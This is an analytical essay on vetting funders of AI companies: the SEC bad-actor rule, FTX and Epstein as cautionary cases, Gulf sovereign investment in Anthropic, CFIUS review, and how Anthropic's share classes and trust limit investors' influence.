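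The SEC's "bad actor" rule covers a company's directors, executive officers and promoters, and anyone the company pays to find investors. It covers someone as a shareholder only if they own at least 20% of the "voting equity securities", a term discussed in Ropes & Gray's *SEC Clarifies Voting Equity Securities for Purposes of the Bad Actor Rules* (2015). Suppose a company has six million voting shares and four million non-voting ones. A funder with 1.2 million voting shares is covered because she has 20% of the votes, even though she owns only 12% of the company. A funder who holds all the non-voting shares and no others owns 40% of the company, but the rule doesn't cover him as a shareholder because he has no votes.

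FTX's stake in Anthropic was below 20% and carried no votes, so the rule wouldn't have covered Bankman-Fried as a shareholder even if a court had already convicted him of fraud. The rule targets people who could influence how a company treats its other investors, and wasn't designed to keep out tainted money.

The "bad actor" rule doesn't cover a buyer who crosses 20% of the votes until that purchase closes, according to McDermott's *SEC Releases a Second Installment of “Bad Actor” Rule Guidance*. A convicted fraudster could therefore buy 30% of the votes in one round without affecting the exemption for that round, but the company would lose the exemption the next time it raised money. Before selling anyone a large voting stake, the company should ask the buyer for a signed statement about each kind of disqualifying event and check the answers against public records.

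### Who can move the funder's money?

A funder with a clean record can still lack effective control over its business. Five checks cover most of the risk, and a competent funder should be able to supply the information for them within a week or two.

| What to check | What to ask for | Why a gap matters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent board | minutes of recent meetings, and the directors' ties to the founder | nobody can stop the founder from making a reckless or dishonest decision |
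| Finance chief | a call without the founder present | the funder may not know what it owns and owes, so later instalments may never arrive |
| Separation of related firms | a list of loans and guarantees between them | losses at one firm can bring down another, or one firm's customers may have a claim on the investment |
| Suitable auditor | the auditor's other clients and its latest letter on weak controls | the accounts may be wrong even though someone signed them |
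| Payment controls | the bank's record of who must approve large payments | one person can send money that belongs to somebody else |

FTX, with its missing board minutes and bank lists, would have had trouble with most of these.

Written policies prove little, so the lawyers should also pick one recent large payment and ask for records showing who requested, approved and released it. Epstein's 2017 gift to Lloyd began with an email telling his accountant to "send 125 k to mit for seth lloyd from gratitude", a reference to Gratitude America, one of Epstein's charitable foundations. The foundation may have done other paperwork, but a recipient who saw only that email would have reason to ask whether anyone there could refuse a payment Epstein requested.

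How much these governance gaps matter depends on whose money the funder holds. A retired founder who invests her own savings doesn't need an independent board, and a small venture fund may reasonably share a part-time finance chief with other funds. But if the funder also holds customers' deposits, control by one person is serious enough to pause the deal until an independent accountant has checked where those deposits are.

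### Unpopular donors and charming frauds

Checking reputations can punish people who are merely disliked and miss frauds who are likable. Whistleblowers and hard negotiators make enemies, some of whom will give bad references. Ito's influential friends approved of Epstein, and leading figures in effective altruism vouched for Bankman-Fried.

As a made-up example, suppose 20 out of 1,000 possible funders are seriously dishonest. A round of reference calls raises doubts about half of the dishonest funders and 10% of the honest ones.

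| | Dishonest | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls raise doubts | 10 | 98 | 108 |
| Calls raise no doubts | 10 | 882 | 892 |

Only 10 of the 108 funders with bad references, or about 9%, are dishonest, so a board that refused all of them would mostly turn away honest people. Good references reduce the chance of dishonesty only from 2% to about 1.1%. A sensible board would look for documents after a bad reference and still check the bank records after a good one.

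The MIT employees who were right about Epstein had read what he had done, so they didn't need to be better judges of character than Ito's friends. A board can assess unpopular funders the same way, by recording their conduct and ignoring opinions of them. A claim that a funder lied to his partners about their shares belongs in the file if someone can support it, while a remark that people find him creepy is at most a reason to ask why.

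Checking records won't expose a fraudster who has never been caught, as Bankman-Fried had not been in 2021. A funder is less able to rely on charm when asked for board minutes or a bank confirmation, though a determined fraudster can forge both.

Some people advised Ito that society is better off when bad people's money goes to good causes. That argument is strongest for a gift that brings the donor no publicity, influence or access. MIT tried to arrange gifts like this but failed, partly because Ito kept cultivating Epstein in the hope of much larger donations.

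Small charities don't have time to investigate everyone who asks about their work, but they can search for a name online in minutes and save reference calls for large offers. Refusing can be harder than checking. The cancer researcher David Agus looked Epstein up online and heard warnings from colleagues, according to *Scientists who rejected Epstein* (2026). He then spent seven years telling Epstein he was too busy, because he was afraid to offend someone who seemed powerful. An organisation with a written policy can tell such a donor that its rules forbid the gift, without accusing him of anything.

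## Government-owned funds

A sovereign wealth fund would usually pass the checks that FTX would have failed. A state owns it, its money comes from reserves or oil revenue, and it will probably still exist when the next instalment is due. It is harder to judge the government behind the fund, including how it treats its critics and what it wants from AI besides a return. Anthropic has changed its position since 2024 on which governments are acceptable.

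### How Anthropic came to accept Gulf money

Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers in March 2024, while FTX's administrators were selling FTX's shares in the company. CNBC's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024) cites one source who said Anthropic's executives had cited national security. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* reports that the founders could reject a buyer but took no part in the talks. The largest buyer was a company linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi are both Gulf monarchies that tolerate little dissent, and it's unclear why Anthropic objected to only one of them.

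That sale brought Anthropic no money. In July 2025, chief executive Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment directly from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which includes Abu Dhabi, and from Qatar. WIRED's *Leaked Memo* published much of his message. About six weeks later, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, confirmed in its own announcement, QIA (2025), that it had joined Anthropic's next round. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund that invests in AI, followed in 2026.

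| Anthropic's fundraising | Gulf funds | Singapore's funds |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, $13 billion | QIA | GIC |
| February 2026, $30 billion | MGX as a co-lead, QIA | GIC as joint lead, Temasek |
| May 2026, $65 billion | MGX | GIC as a co-lead, Temasek |
| November 2026, stock market listing | MGX bought more shares | GIC planned to stay invested |

The February names come from Anthropic (2026). The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is not on the May list, but Anthropic named only significant investors, so QIA may have bought a small additional stake or kept its existing one.

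In 2025 Anthropic itself began asking for Middle Eastern state money, a smaller change than press accounts suggest. The exclusion CNBC reported had covered only Saudi Arabia, and a company linked to Abu Dhabi had agreed to buy Anthropic shares 16 months before the memo. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), however, reports that Anthropic first ruled out the region's money on national security and moral grounds, then backtracked. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) describes Middle Eastern state money as a source that Anthropic had previously ignored.

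None of the announcements gives the size of MGX's stake, but later disclosures allow a rough estimate. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg the stake had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion after Anthropic's first day of trading. Anthropic closed that day valued at just under $1.8 trillion, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). A stake is worth at least as much as the gain on it, so MGX must own more than 1.1% of Anthropic.

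Allowing for dilution, Anthropic's share price had risen roughly fourfold since the February round. If MGX had bought all its shares at the February price, it would have spent $6 billion to $7 billion on a 1.5% stake now worth about $26 billion. MGX paid less for some shares and more for others, so the true figures could be quite different, but Abu Dhabi has still made a very large profit on a small stake.

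### One fund, three competitors

Abu Dhabi began planning MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and wants it to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 launched the fund in 2024. MGX also owns shares in two of Anthropic's main competitors. It co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, which was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company, and joined a $20 billion round at xAI, as Varghese reports. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which also leases out computing capacity.

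Other Gulf funds hold stakes in xAI. Semafor lists HUMAIN, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and Qatar's QIA. A company that refuses investment from one Gulf state will therefore often find that the same state or a neighbouring one has invested in a competitor.

It is normal for a large fund to hold stakes in several competitors, but confidential information from one company can then influence the fund's dealings with another. At one meeting in October 2026, MGX's directors reviewed Anthropic and noted revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic had given MGX a confidential forecast of its computing needs, the same people could have had that forecast in mind when they decided how much to pay for OpenAI shares or how hard to bargain over SpaceX's capacity. A board can ask which people at the fund will see its documents, whether they also handle competitors,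 and whether the fund would accept seeing only the company's accounts.

### The argument in Amodei's memo

The memo is unusually useful because Amodei wrote it for staff and listed the drawbacks himself. In the parts that WIRED published, he argues roughly as follows:

1. The Middle East has at least $100 billion of capital available.
2. Without access to it, Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier.
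3. Anthropic had wanted a rule to keep big AI data centres out of the region. It didn't get one, and competitors now gain an advantage from deals that Anthropic considers dangerous.
4. Data centres and chips would give authoritarian governments control over part of the AI supply chain, which they could use for military dominance or to pressure democracies. A "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" would not.
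5. Anthropic should therefore find out how much it can raise without agreeing to anything else, and "hold firm" if investors ask for more.

Amodei conceded that the money would probably enrich "dictators" and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he thought it would be very hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

The second step looks weaker now than it did in 2025. By October 2026, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz. If MGX had spent $6 billion to $7 billion, all of it on Anthropic, that would be less than 5% of the $141 billion. The February announcement named 37 investors besides Microsoft and Nvidia, and only two were from the Gulf. Anthropic could probably have completed that round without those two.

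However, Amodei couldn't have known in July 2025 that investors would offer so much, and Anthropic's computing commitments far exceed its cash. Gulf money seems to have been a reasonable precaution in 2025 and mostly a convenience by 2026. A board that accepts a doubtful funder for lack of alternatives should reconsider once it has one, yet MGX was still adding to its stake in November 2026.

The distinction between shares and data centres is more convincing. A government with a data centre on its territory can cut the power, seize the chips or pressure the staff, and might be able to copy a model running there. A shareholder with 1.5% of a company in San Francisco can do none of this. Data centres in the Gulf can also be attacked. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026).

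But one kind of deal can lead to the other, and the same government can want both. MGX financially backed OpenAI's Stargate data centre project in January 2025, and four months later OpenAI announced plans for a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The investment may not have led to the data centre, since OpenAI was making similar offers to other governments and the US supported the plan. MGX and its partners have also bought Aligned Data Centers, so MGX can be both an AI company's shareholder and a supplier of its computing capacity. An AI company that wants a purely financial relationship would also have to check who owns its data centres.

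### How an investor without votes gains influence

Amodei called the remaining risk "soft power", meaning the influence a fund has because it may invest again.

Suppose a state fund has invested $2 billion in each of a company's last two rounds, and the company's budget assumes another $2 billion next year. The fund then mentions that its government would welcome a training cluster. It has no contractual right to demand one, but it doesn't need to make a threat, because the finance chief already knows that the company might lose next year's investment if it refuses. If the company has signed leases that depend on that money, refusing will be very hard.

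Amodei wrote that he worried the largest investments might not be available without such concessions. He planned to refuse any that were requested, but he gave staff no way to check that the company had done so. A stronger plan would list the forbidden concessions before the first payment, require managers to report every request for one to the board, and leave the fund's next payment out of the budget until it arrives.

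Anthropic is in a better position to refuse now that it has a lot of cash and can sell shares on the stock market. The danger is greater for a smaller AI company that copies Anthropic's policy but lacks those alternatives.

Amodei also expected critics to call him a hypocrite. He replied that a company can consistently want a ban on something and still do it reluctantly after the ban fails and everyone else goes ahead. This is logically sound, since a company can support a carbon tax and still burn gas. But the same argument would justify anything competitors do, including building data centres in the Gulf, which Anthropic refuses to do. Anthropic therefore needs a separate reason to take the money but not build there, and its reason is the risk of giving authoritarian governments control over AI. The strength of its position depends on how well it keeps investment separate from control.

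### The record of MGX's chairman

In June 2026, The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* contrasted Abu Dhabi's investment in Anthropic with the company's public statements. Anthropic had published a policy paper that May arguing that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. The paper criticised China for using AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, but didn't mention that an Abu Dhabi state fund owned part of Anthropic.

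The Intercept reports that the UAE has no political parties or free press and that political dissidents face torture. The US State Department's human rights report for 2024 describes credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and repression of people abroad. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, gives the country 18 out of 100.

The Intercept's most serious material concerns one man. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs MGX and G42, and is the UAE's national security adviser. The evidence that links him to surveillance comes from several places:

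- The New York Times reported in 2019 that the Emirati government was using a messaging app called ToTok to spy on people.
- Bill Marczak, a researcher at Citizen Lab, which investigates digital spying, tied the app to Tahnoon and G42 in 2020. He also placed Tahnoon at the centre of other hacking and surveillance operations.
- A former G42 engineer told WIRED that AI had analysed all of ToTok's calls and messages for anything the government considered suspicious.

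A newspaper investigation, a researcher's analysis and a former employee's account are much more than a rumour, though they aren't court findings. G42 declined to comment, and neither it nor MGX responded to The Intercept's requests to interview Tahnoon. If a private funder had this record, a board with other offers would have good grounds to refuse its money. Anthropic would need to explain why a state fund should face a lower standard than an individual.

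The Intercept concedes that MGX's stake is probably small and its influence limited. But Matthew Tokson, a law professor it interviewed, concluded that Anthropic's arguments against authoritarian AI reflect a cynical policy position more than a sincere belief in democracy. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a company can sincerely want to keep powerful AI away from dictators while believing that a small shareholding won't give it to them. The investment shows that Anthropic is willing to enrich an authoritarian government, as Amodei told his staff, and the policy paper would have been more honest if it had mentioned this.

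The Intercept also found internet records indicating that G42 and MGX had set up their systems so that staff could use Claude. The records don't show what anyone did with it. This access may still matter more than the shares, because someone could use Claude to sort through intercepted messages. Amodei's memo described selling to the region as purely positive as long as Anthropic builds no data centres there and enforces its usage policy. That policy is harder to enforce against a customer whose chairman also controls a fund that might invest in the next round.

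### Why Singapore's funds draw less objection

Singapore's GIC has played a larger part in Anthropic's funding than MGX. GIC first invested in September 2025, making what it calls a significant investment (GIC, 2026), and Temasek followed in 2026. Yet The Intercept's criticism of Anthropic's state investors doesn't mention GIC or Temasek.

MGX differs from Singapore's GIC in its chairman's other job and in what his government has reportedly done with surveillance technology. The UAE also wants to become a centre of AI computing, which gives it a reason to ask for more than a return. The objection to MGX can't simply be government ownership, limited democracy or political control, because GIC is also government-owned, Freedom House rates Singapore only partly free, and GIC's chairmen have been serving or former prime ministers.

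A board can turn these differences into four questions about any state fund:

- Does the person who controls it also run an intelligence, police or surveillance service?
- Has the government used technology against its critics, and could the AI company's products help it do so again?
- Does the government want something the company has decided not to give, such as a training cluster on its territory?
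- Does it have close technology ties with a government that the company wants to keep away from its models?

MGX raises concerns on at least the first three questions. GIC does much better on the first and third, but Singapore also restricts speech and monitors its population, so the second still needs an answer. A board should ask these questions about Qatar's fund, QIA, separately. It shouldn't hold Tahnoon's record against QIA's managers just because they work in the same region, though Qatar is also a monarchy with little room for opposition.

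Anthropic has no obvious reason, based on these questions, to exclude Saudi Arabia and accept Abu Dhabi. If it had better information about one of them in 2024, such as a specific security threat, it hasn't said so. A board that applies written questions to every state fund can at least explain its decisions to staff, and will notice when it treats two similar governments differently.

A yes to any one of these questions is a red flag. A yes to both of the first two nearly rules out the fund as an investor in a company that says it exists partly to prevent AI-powered repression. In MGX's case, the best counterarguments are that its stake is small and gives it no control, but both can change as a fund keeps investing.

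### When the US government reviews an investment

A board doesn't have to judge the security risk alone. The law firm Sidley explains in *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor* (2026) that CFIUS, the US committee on foreign investment, can block a deal or set conditions on it. Only the president can formally prohibit a deal, but most investors withdraw once they learn that CFIUS will recommend prohibition.

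CFIUS can always review a deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, so it can exist well below 50% of the shares. Since a 2018 law, the committee can also review smaller stakes in businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. For these, it needs the investor to get at least one of three rights:

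- a seat on the board, an observer at its meetings, or the right to nominate either
- access to important technical information that isn't public
- a role in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares

A passive investor with none of these rights generally stays outside the review. It can still receive financial results, because the rules don't count them as technical information. State funds therefore have a strong reason to ask only for accounts, which also suits a company that wants to limit their influence.

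Most filings are voluntary, but one is mandatory when a foreign government acquires a "substantial interest" in a sensitive business. Under the Treasury's regulations, this means that the investor gets at least 25% of the company's votes and a single foreign government holds at least 49% of the investor. A filing can also be mandatory for a much smaller stake if the company makes technology that it would need a US licence to export to the investor.

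| What a wholly state-owned fund buys in a sensitive business | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the votes and quarterly accounts | generally no | no |
| 2% of the votes and a board observer | yes | usually only if the technology would need an export licence |
| 30% of the votes | yes | yes |

The parties must make a mandatory filing at least 30 days before the deal closes. If they don't, the penalty can reach the full value of the deal.

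Few state funds will reach the 25% threshold at a large AI company. At Anthropic, a fund would need to buy about half of all the Class A shares, which would cost roughly $320 billion at the November offer price. The other mandatory filing is more relevant. It depends on whether a trained model needs an export licence, and the rules on that have changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department announced controls on the model files of the most advanced closed models, and in May it said it would withdraw those controls. Lawyers should check the current rules before every round that gives a foreign investor any right beyond seeing the accounts.

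A company can also file voluntarily. If CFIUS clears the deal, the parties get a "safe harbour", which generally protects them from a later review. Without one, CFIUS can review a deal years after it closed.

### The Saudi stake in Rain AI

A CFIUS review after a deal closes can force an investor to sell its stake. In 2022, Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, was a lead investor in a $25 million round for Rain AI, a California startup that designed chips inspired by the brain. OpenAI's Sam Altman had also invested in the startup. CFIUS later told Prosperity7 to undo the deal, and the fund sold its shares to the Silicon Valley firm Grep VC, according to Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023).

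That account rests on unnamed sources. CFIUS wouldn't comment, and the companies and Altman didn't respond. Bloomberg doesn't give the committee's exact reason or say what rights Prosperity7 had, but it links the decision to wider American concern about Gulf funds' ties to China. Aramco had invested billions of dollars in China's energy sector, and the US was trying to keep advanced AI chips out of Chinese hands. A Saudi investor with access to a new chip design could have seemed like a way around those controls.

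Gulf funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so American policy no longer fits well with the description by EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business newsletter, which called the case an example of the US blocking Arab capital from strategic industries. A lead investor in a chip designer can also pose quite different risks from a minority investor in a huge AI company, especially if only the lead investor sees technical plans.

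CFIUS stepped in after the round had closed, even though the deal was small. After a forced sale, the company usually keeps the money, but the shares go to a new owner and the company loses an investor it may have counted on for the next round. A startup that wants a foreign state fund to lead its round should consider a voluntary CFIUS filing.

### Faster reviews for repeat investors

US policy has become more welcoming since the Rain AI case. In February 2025, President Trump ordered a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries, including sovereign wealth funds. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the order also called for security conditions, such as requiring these investors to avoid partnering with US adversaries.

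The Treasury's Known Investor Program would let investors who file often with CFIUS provide detailed information about themselves before they propose a deal, so that CFIUS can concentrate on the terms later. A pilot has run since May 2025, and the Treasury asked for public comments in February 2026. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), the proposed criteria cover an investor's history with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or "Adversary Countries", but don't limit the programme to particular countries.

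Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who oversees investment security, described the process as "super deep due diligence" on frequent filers. He expects the programme to begin early in 2027, according to The National's *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026). The programme won't change the formal deadlines or which deals CFIUS can review. The pilot's participant list is confidential, so a board can't look up whether MGX or QIA is on it. The board can ask the fund, but shouldn't treat participation as approval.

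Checking the investor once and the terms each time makes sense, since GIC or MGX will probably change little from one quarter to the next, but an investor's partners can change between deals. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that even investment from allies can indirectly give hostile parties access. It cites a German company's attempt to buy another German company with US operations, which CFIUS flagged because a Chinese investment firm owned the buyer. A fast track that relied on the buyer's German address would have missed the Chinese ownership.

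The US government also has a strong interest in approving Gulf investments. The Trump administration counts a $1.4 trillion technology investment framework with the UAE among its economic commitments, along with $1.2 trillion from Qatar and $1 trillion from Saudi Arabia. New foreign direct investment in the US from all countries totaled $232.2 billion in 2025, about a sixth of the UAE figure alone. This doesn't show that officials will approve a dangerous deal, but a company that already has doubts about a Gulf fund shouldn't assume that a government seeking investment from the same country will be stricter than the company's own board.

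### What CFIUS doesn't check

CFIUS looks for risks to American national security. When a foreign government controls the investor, the law requires CFIUS to consider that country's record on weapons proliferation, its cooperation against terrorism and the risk that it will pass on military technology. The list doesn't include human rights, so a government that tortures its critics could still pass if it cooperated with Washington and kept American technology secure.

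The review also isn't designed to assess whether the investment will enrich a ruler, damage trust in a safety-focused company or make its managers reluctant to offend a future funder. If the investor gets no rights beyond access to financial information, CFIUS may have no power to examine the deal. The stake Amodei described is safer for Anthropic's independence because it is passive, but it may get no outside scrutiny for the same reason.

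The board therefore has to check the government's record itself. It can start with the State Department's country reports and Freedom House's ratings, then look for investigations of the officials who control the fund. It should also talk to people the government has targeted, because they may know which technologies it used and which companies supplied them. If the fund or its affiliates are customers, the company has evidence that outsiders can't get. Anthropic could examine how G42 and MGX use Claude, to the extent that its contracts allow, and have someone with no role in fundraising decide whether either has broken Anthropic's rules.

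## Share terms that limit an investor's influence

Amodei's case for Gulf money depended on keeping each stake purely financial. A company can do part of this by issuing shares without votes, board seats or vetoes. But share terms can't remove the company's need for the next payment or for someone else's data centres.

### How funders gain power, and what limits it

| Source of power | Term that limits it | What the term leaves open |
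|---|---|---|
| Votes | non-voting shares | votes the law requires, and votes that return when someone else buys the shares |
| Board or observer seat | no seat, or a duty to leave the room when the funder has a conflict | private calls to managers |
| Veto | a short list of matters, and consent from several investors instead of one | a threat to skip the next round |
| Information rights | accounts only, sent to named people | what the funder learns as a supplier or reseller |
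| Money paid in stages | conditions that an outsider can verify, or full payment at closing | pressure to meet the conditions |
| Supply of computing power | guaranteed capacity, long notice periods and several suppliers | the supplier's choice of whom to serve first when chips are scarce |

Non-voting shares, such as those Anthropic issued to Bankman-Fried, are the simplest of these limits, but their holders rarely lose every vote. Delaware law, for example, generally lets the holders of a class vote on a charter change that would worsen that class's rights.

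An observer attends board meetings and reads the board papers but can't vote. This role can be nearly as useful as a board seat to a funder that mainly wants information, so a company should limit observers as carefully as it limits directors.

Vetoes need close reading because the important details may be in documents other than the charter. Before Anthropic's stock market listing, its preferred shareholders elected one of seven directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) explains that under an older charter, certain decisions needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the investors' director. On a seven-seat board, 61% means five people, so four votes were enough only if the investors' director cast one of them. A separate, secret agreement listed these decisions. By September 2026, the charter gave her a say only over certain share issues,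 though loops suspected that a private agreement with investors gave her more.

The listing ended the preferred shareholders' separate right to a board seat. Investors who had relied on that right now depend on the general shareholder vote, which the founders control.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic described five classes of common stock in its October 2026 filing. Only Classes A and N earn anything.

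| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, founders and other investors | general matters, with 49.9% of the vote between all holders | a share of the company's value |
| N | mainly business partners | nothing, unless the law requires a vote | the same as Class A |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has one share | electing and removing four of the seven directors | nothing |
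| F | a company owned by the seven co-founders, which has one share | general matters, including the other three directors, with 50.1% of the vote | nothing |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | a limited set of matters | nothing |

Anthropic introduced Class F with the listing. It wanted the class partly to insulate the founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and without Class F they would have given up votes along with the money. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing more shares can't dilute the 50.1%.

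The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in Anthropic. There are currently four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; the national security specialist Richard Fontaine; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Zinner reports that trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees themselves. A funder therefore can't buy a seat on the trust, although it could still try to persuade the trustees.

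*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's trustees have no authority over the company's daily management or strategy. They can't refuse a harmful deal themselves, though they can choose directors who would.

### What $64 billion of shares can decide

An investor who bought 10% of Anthropic's Class A shares at the offer price would have paid about $64 billion and received just under 5% of the general vote, because the whole class holds 49.9% of that vote.

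| Holder | General vote | Directors it can elect alone |
|---|---|---|
| Investor with 10% of Class A | 4.99% | 0 |
| Amazon, with only Class N | 0% | 0 |
| Founders' Class F share | 50.1% | 3 |
| Trust's Class T share | 0% | 3, plus a fourth whose election needs additional approval |

The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. These shares make up nearly 22% of the class and raise the founders' combined vote to about 61%. An outside investor who wanted to replace the chief executive would have to persuade the board, and outsiders elect none of its members.

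The investor would have more power if the founders disagreed. Unless most of them agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a merger, 60% of Class F votes do too. The investor's 10% of Class A then counts as 10% of the whole vote, about twice its usual weight.

Class F also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Class A holders would then decide general matters and elect three directors. The trust would still elect the other four, because Class T has no expiry date. An investor who waits long enough could therefore gain real influence over mergers and charter changes, but not a majority of the board.

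These terms protect Anthropic from its shareholders better than from its founders. If the founders decided to make a concession to get a funder's money, the outside shareholders couldn't stop them. The trust's directors could, if they learned of it in time. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Any safety-focused company could require a similar warning before its largest funding agreements.

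### How a sale can restore votes

Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. This makes the stock easier to sell, because buyers would probably pay less for shares that could never vote. But it also means Anthropic has suspended these votes only until such a sale.

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon owned about 1.94 billion Class N shares after the listing and Google about 1.77 billion. If Amazon sold its whole stake to one unaffiliated buyer, the number of Class A shares would rise from about 7.73 billion to 9.67 billion, and the buyer would hold 20% of the class and 10% of the general vote. A single buyer of both stakes would hold 32% of Class A and 16% of the general vote, which would rise to 32% if Class F had lapsed.

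These stakes were worth about $308 billion together at the offer price, so few buyers could afford them, and sales on the exchange would spread the votes among many people. One buyer could more easily afford a large non-voting stake in a smaller company. The company's board should ask for a right to approve the buyer, or keep the shares non-voting until they are sold on a public market.

Caps on ownership have a similar gap, because the investor can waive them. Amazon's agreements limit it to 12% of Anthropic and Google's limit it to 14.99%, but *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) notes that each investor can waive its own cap. Amazon already owns 14.6% of the outstanding stock, but the cap probably uses a larger count that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not issued, since 1.94 billion shares are 12% of about 16 billion. If Amazon converted all its remaining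 notes, it would own 23.6%. A cap that the investor can waive protects the investor, perhaps from accounting or regulatory trouble, more than it protects the company.

### Can anyone overrule the trust?

Before the listing, loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust, but assumed that the trust's unpublished agreement would let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. If that majority had included outside shareholders, a large funder's votes could have mattered a great deal.

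Anthropic published the trust agreement with its October filing. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, a funder who wanted to remove the trust would have to win over both groups. That would be difficult, but both groups own shares and would benefit from a deal that raised the share price. The trust would therefore protect less well against an offer that makes everyone at Anthropic richer than against a hostile investor.

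Employees probably hold their share of this power through their Class E votes. Rijo found that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, so Google can't gain votes by hiring them. It could still influence employees who are thinking about leaving.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He describes it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' careers fit that description. Trustees can remain independent of a funder without understanding AI, but they need help from people who understand it to recognise which requests are dangerous, such as a request for early access to a model that the funder presents as routine testing.

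### How Microsoft gained leverage without a vote

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft had no say in the decision and learned of it only shortly before the public did.

But OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres, and it had no comparable replacement for Microsoft. Semafor reported that weekend that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, and that much of the money came as cloud computing instead of cash. Microsoft also had a licence to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, so it could carry on for some time even if OpenAI collapsed.

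Within three days, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to join them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. The board agreed to bring Altman back the following night, and most of its members left.

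It's hard to separate Microsoft's influence from that of the employees. Many were loyal to Altman, and a planned share sale that would have made some of them rich was in doubt, so they might have threatened to quit even without Microsoft. But 700 people can't easily move their research to a new company that has no chips, and Microsoft could offer them salaries and computing power at once. That offer made their threat believable, and Microsoft didn't need shareholder rights to make the offer.

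Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board after the crisis and gave it up in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the companies' relationship. This reduced what Microsoft could see at board meetings, but OpenAI still needed Microsoft's data centres.

### What Amazon and Google can do without votes

Amazon and Google are in a similar position at Anthropic. They own 28% of the company between them, supply much of its computing power, resell its models and build competing ones. Anthropic told investors that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

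Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can end either agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. The minimum payments give Anthropic a claim to capacity for years, which is some protection if a supplier wants to drop Anthropic as a customer. They also prevent Anthropic from leaving a supplier whose behaviour it dislikes.

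Both companies also pay in stages. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. Anthropic therefore has to rely more on Amazon to unlock each payment. Google had up to $20 billion of conditional financing left to provide before the listing, some of it tied to revenue targets. It then bought $10 billion of shares, which halved the remaining amount and gave Anthropic that $10 billion without further conditions. A company worried about a funder's influence should seek to replace conditional financing with unconditional money in the same way, even if it gets less in total.

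When $6.2 billion of Amazon's old loans to Anthropic fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by paying Anthropic less under certain commercial agreements. In a dispute, Anthropic could therefore lose income it expected from Amazon as a customer.

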